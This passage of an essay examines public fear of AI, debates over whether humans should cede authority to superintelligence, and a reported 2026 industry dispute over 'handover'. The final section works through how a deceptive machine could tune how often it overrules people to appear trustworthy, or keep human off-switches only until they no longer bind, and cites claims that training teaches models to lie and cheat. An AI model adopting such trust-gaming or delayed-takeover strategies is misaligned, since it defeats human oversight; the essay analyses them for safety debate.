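| Pollster | Question, in substance | Answer | What the question measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited | General unease |
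| Reuters/Ipsos | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned | Fear of job loss |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Are you concerned that someone could use AI to cause political chaos? | 77% concerned | Fear of misuse |
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 43% very or somewhat concerned | Fear of extinction, from any motive |

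Even answers to the last question don't show what motive people have in mind. Someone could say they were very concerned because they expect a machine to hate us, to build over us as the builder built over the ants, or to be used by terrorists. Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, which 27% gave, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

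Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi compared near and distant fears about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased decisions, than about a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence. News headlines about catastrophe increased their fear of it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

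The 2026 figures also concern everyday matters. Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would increase electricity costs. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) reports that Americans worry about children, power bills and livelihoods.

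These complaints could still lead people to see the machine as hostile. People compete for jobs and electricity, so under the stereotype content model, a machine that seems to take them will look colder. This could happen even if the machine wished everyone well and its owners, rather than the machine, had decided whom to replace.

In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some of them may not expect such an AI to be an enemy, just as people can oppose a dictatorship without thinking the dictator hates them.

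### Fear of what is different

Hanson thinks fear of AI often has more to do with people than with machines. In the Quillette essay he calls it *othering*, or singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it seems dangerously different. He thinks it comes partly from prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly from fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AI will be like.

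Hanson develops the second point in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*. Human cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Even without AI, then, our descendants would soon have very different values from ours, and some might appear while we are still alive and be more powerful than we are. Hanson asks whether it can matter so much that some of our successors come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. He grants that a single AI that suddenly overtook everyone would be less likely to respect the property of the people it left behind, but he finds this scenario implausible.

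One of his readers replied that many people who fear AI, including the reader, welcome new technology in general. The history of the debate supports this, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were prominent among the technology-loving Extropians. A general fear of the future can hardly explain their fear of AI, but it may explain more of the public unease found in polls.

Carlsmith agrees that concern about AI is fear of an uncontrolled other, but asks whether such fear is always a vice. Suppose Bob likes to murder and you don't. If Bob acquires a lot of power, you have good reason to fear for your children. Tolerance has never required people to ignore such differences. He adds that those most worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, don't object to minds made of silicon and are generally happy to care about machines that can feel.

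The two also disagree about how different from us the machines will be. Hanson expects AI systems to think roughly as people do, because companies will build them to fill human roles, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that machines that fit into the economy will share human values, since an accountant who embezzles may have fitted into the office for years. He also doubts that laws would restrain machines that held most of the hard power.

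Carlsmith argues that Hanson's view of our descendants, even if right, may support a different conclusion from the one Hanson wants. If future humans will have values that we would find horrifying even after careful thought, we have reason to worry about them too, and perhaps to exert more control over the future. Carlsmith is uncomfortable with such control and thinks Hanson is right to notice its danger.

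Carlsmith has the better argument about whether difference can justify fear, because that depends on what the difference is. Unlike with Bob, though, nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, so it can be reasonable to distrust one that is probably benevolent. Suppose that trusting a dangerous superintelligence would be 99 times as bad as turning away a benevolent one. Distrust is then the better choice whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the machine is dangerous.

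The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares human defences such as anxiety to a smoke detector. The detector goes off when someone burns the toast, because one that never did might also miss a fire. People whose sense of danger works this way will treat many harmless strangers as threats, and they may be right to do so.

Unlike toast that sets off a smoke alarm, a superintelligence might react to being distrusted. Hanson warns that machines people had enslaved might revolt, with great loss of life, and that the main danger is that fear will keep people from freeing them. In Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, too, fear gives each side a reason to strike first. So distrust can do much more harm than depriving people of the benefits they turn away, and the 1% threshold is too low if distrust makes an attack more likely.

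A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended another part of Hanson's charge, that people imagine all AI systems as one team. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, the commenter argued, but they want different things and don't see themselves as a group. Machines might likewise take different sides in any conflict. Another reader agreed that this would help if many of the machines were reliably on our side, but thought that otherwise the result might look much the same to us.

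### A kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that it isn't enough for a superintelligence to mean well. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that machines in control might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Most people who worry about this try to work out how to make the machines kind, but Sparrow objects to machines owning us at all.

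His argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of *republicanism*, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. Republicans think you are free only if nobody has the power to stop you, whenever they like, from doing what you want. They therefore consider a slave unfree even if his master never gives an order, whereas a more familiar view of freedom requires only that nobody actually stops you.

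Pettit calls this condition *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A democratic government that taxes its citizens interferes with them, but they can challenge the tax and vote the government out. A superintelligence might consult people just as carefully, but if they could not stop it, it would consult them only because it chose to.

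Pettit's practical test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people living beside even a friendly superintelligence would fail it. They would know that their good fortune might not last, so they would try to please the machine, much as dogs try to please us, and would struggle to make plans without worrying how it might respond.

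Russell has suggested that a machine could carry out human decisions instead of making its own, as a civil service does for an elected parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but replies that citizens control a government only because they can ultimately overthrow it. People could not overthrow a machine able to defeat every attempt to limit its power.

A superintelligence might also bind itself. Sparrow argues that even a machine certain never to want to harm people would dominate them if it had the power to do so. In his view, people would be free only if the machine *could not* act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if it had misunderstood what people wanted.

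The self-binding reply deserves more credit than this. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a machine could help people build a switch it could not reach, or other machines with the power to stop it, while it was still weak enough for people to enforce the arrangement. But the ropes held because Ulysses could not break them, and a superintelligence would have to bind a later self far more capable than the one that made the arrangement. If the arrangement did hold, people would have real power over the machine, which is what Sparrow says freedom requires.

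A written promise would be much weaker. Dean Ball, who runs the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, discusses this weakness in *These Parchment Barriers*. The title is James Madison's phrase for limits on power that exist only on paper. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Ball worries that states will have less reason to listen to their people once machines can replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A superintelligence that needed no human cooperation would have even less reason to keep a promise to people.

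The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a more basic objection to republicanism in 2017. Any group strong enough to stop a tyrant is also strong enough to become one, so by the republican definition nobody is ever free. Your neighbours, for example, could overpower you if they all agreed to. Republicans can answer that the neighbours would have to agree, and that each of them would still need the others' goodwill afterwards. That makes domination a matter of degree, and a single superintelligence that did not have to persuade anyone would be an extreme case.

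A mother also dominates her newborn on Pettit's definition, and hardly anyone objects, because a newborn cannot run its own life and will one day be able to. Adults can already run theirs, so they could have a good reason to resist even a superintelligence they knew to be benevolent. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

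### The dispute of November 2026

Leading figures in the AI industry had a similar argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some people at Anthropic expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems. The case for doing so starts with the claim that people should drive less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it may be irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge.

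| Who | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, according to Mills | Humanity will safely hand over authority, and in many cases should |
| An Anthropic spokesperson | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has often called for human control, and the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief | Nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI |
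| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | People should have agency over the future |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | Many people in AI safety expect a handover, and only some of them welcome it |
| Elon Musk | People will be like pet Labradors, though machine computation could give human brains a continued advantage |
| Wes Moore, governor of Maryland | God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, and did not give it to robots |

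Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and had described in a 2024 essay one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* includes the full text of Amodei's reply, posted the same day. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, but that even if they were right, society should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He said he thinks exactly the same about government by AI.

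Amodei thinks automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, will often save lives, but he wants limits where it puts people out of work too quickly or lets AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Castro notes that Axios stood by its report. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Most of the people in the table work for competing AI companies, so each had a commercial reason to sound like the defender of human freedom.

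The distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound, but people could lose control one task at a time. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes how this could happen in business. If human managers only slow a company down, competition will push them to give up control, and people could lose their leading role in the economy without anyone voting for it. According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly worries that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

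Amodei's appeal to democracy has critics too. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted to build such machines, and that a legitimate process would start by asking whether to build them at all. Mowshowitz says not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wanted exactly what its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is close to Sparrow's argument. OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, which would reduce the gap itself instead of relying on the AI's goodwill. The limits would change as safety techniques improve, however, and would work only if every leading developer accepted them.

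Human control of AI has dangers too. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* supports Ball's defence of human primacy but warns that the restrictions he suggested in a lecture could leave a few companies with a monopoly. In Pettit's terms, everyone else would then be subject to whoever controlled the machines.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports Altman's view that offering a cure for cancer in return for all control over the future is a terrible sales pitch. Neither he nor Wang had to claim that a superintelligence would hate anyone. Many people would turn down this offer even if the machine making it were sincere.

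### Reasons nobody can follow

Ball gives another reason why a superior mind would be hard to judge. In Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he says that it is, almost by definition, very hard to predict what something more intelligent than you will do. In 2016, for example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first suspected was a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game.

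The commentators knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, and they found out within hours whether the move had worked. People might have neither advantage with a superintelligence. Suppose one refuses to release the design of a cheap new fertiliser because it foresees that the resulting boom will lead to a war in forty years. To farmers, it would look like a machine withholding food. If it was right and people accepted its decision, the war would never happen, so they would never see evidence that it had been right.

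A deceptive machine could avoid such quarrels by giving people what they asked for. Suppose a benevolent machine would overrule people in 5% of major decisions, because it sees dangers they have missed, while a deceptive one would overrule them in only 1%, to win their trust. With these invented figures, the less often a machine overrules people, the more likely it is to be deceptive, so a pleasant record could mislead them.

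If the machine overrules people in the first decision, the odds become 5 to 1 that it is benevolent. If it goes along with them a hundred times in a row, the odds become about 62 to 1 that it is deceptive, because a benevolent machine would do that with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and a deceptive one with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most people would probably draw the opposite conclusion in both cases, as Cheng's participants did when they trusted the flattering model. A deceptive machine that understood the calculation could also overrule people 5% of the time, so that people could not use its record to tell which kind it was.

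Christiano thinks current training methods already encourage this kind of deception. In the lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly lie to people and manipulate them to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Such training could make a machine seem warmer without making it kinder. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

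A superintelligence could explain its actions to us, which a vet cannot do for a gorilla. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* proposes new institutions to make AI systems' high-stakes actions intelligible, at least within limits. But an explanation simple enough for people to follow might leave out the real reason, and a deceptive machine could give an equally convincing explanation. People could also ask for predictions they can check, such as next year's harvest with and without a new fertiliser. Accurate predictions would show that the machine understood farming, but a machine that meant harm could make them too, so they are evidence of what the stereotype content model calls competence, not of warmth.

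A machine would give better evidence of goodwill by doing something that a hostile machine would have strong reason to avoid, such as leaving people the power to stop it, year after year, when it could take that power away. This would also partly meet Sparrow's objection, as long as the power was real. But a patient hostile machine might do the same until it was sure that people could no longer use that power.
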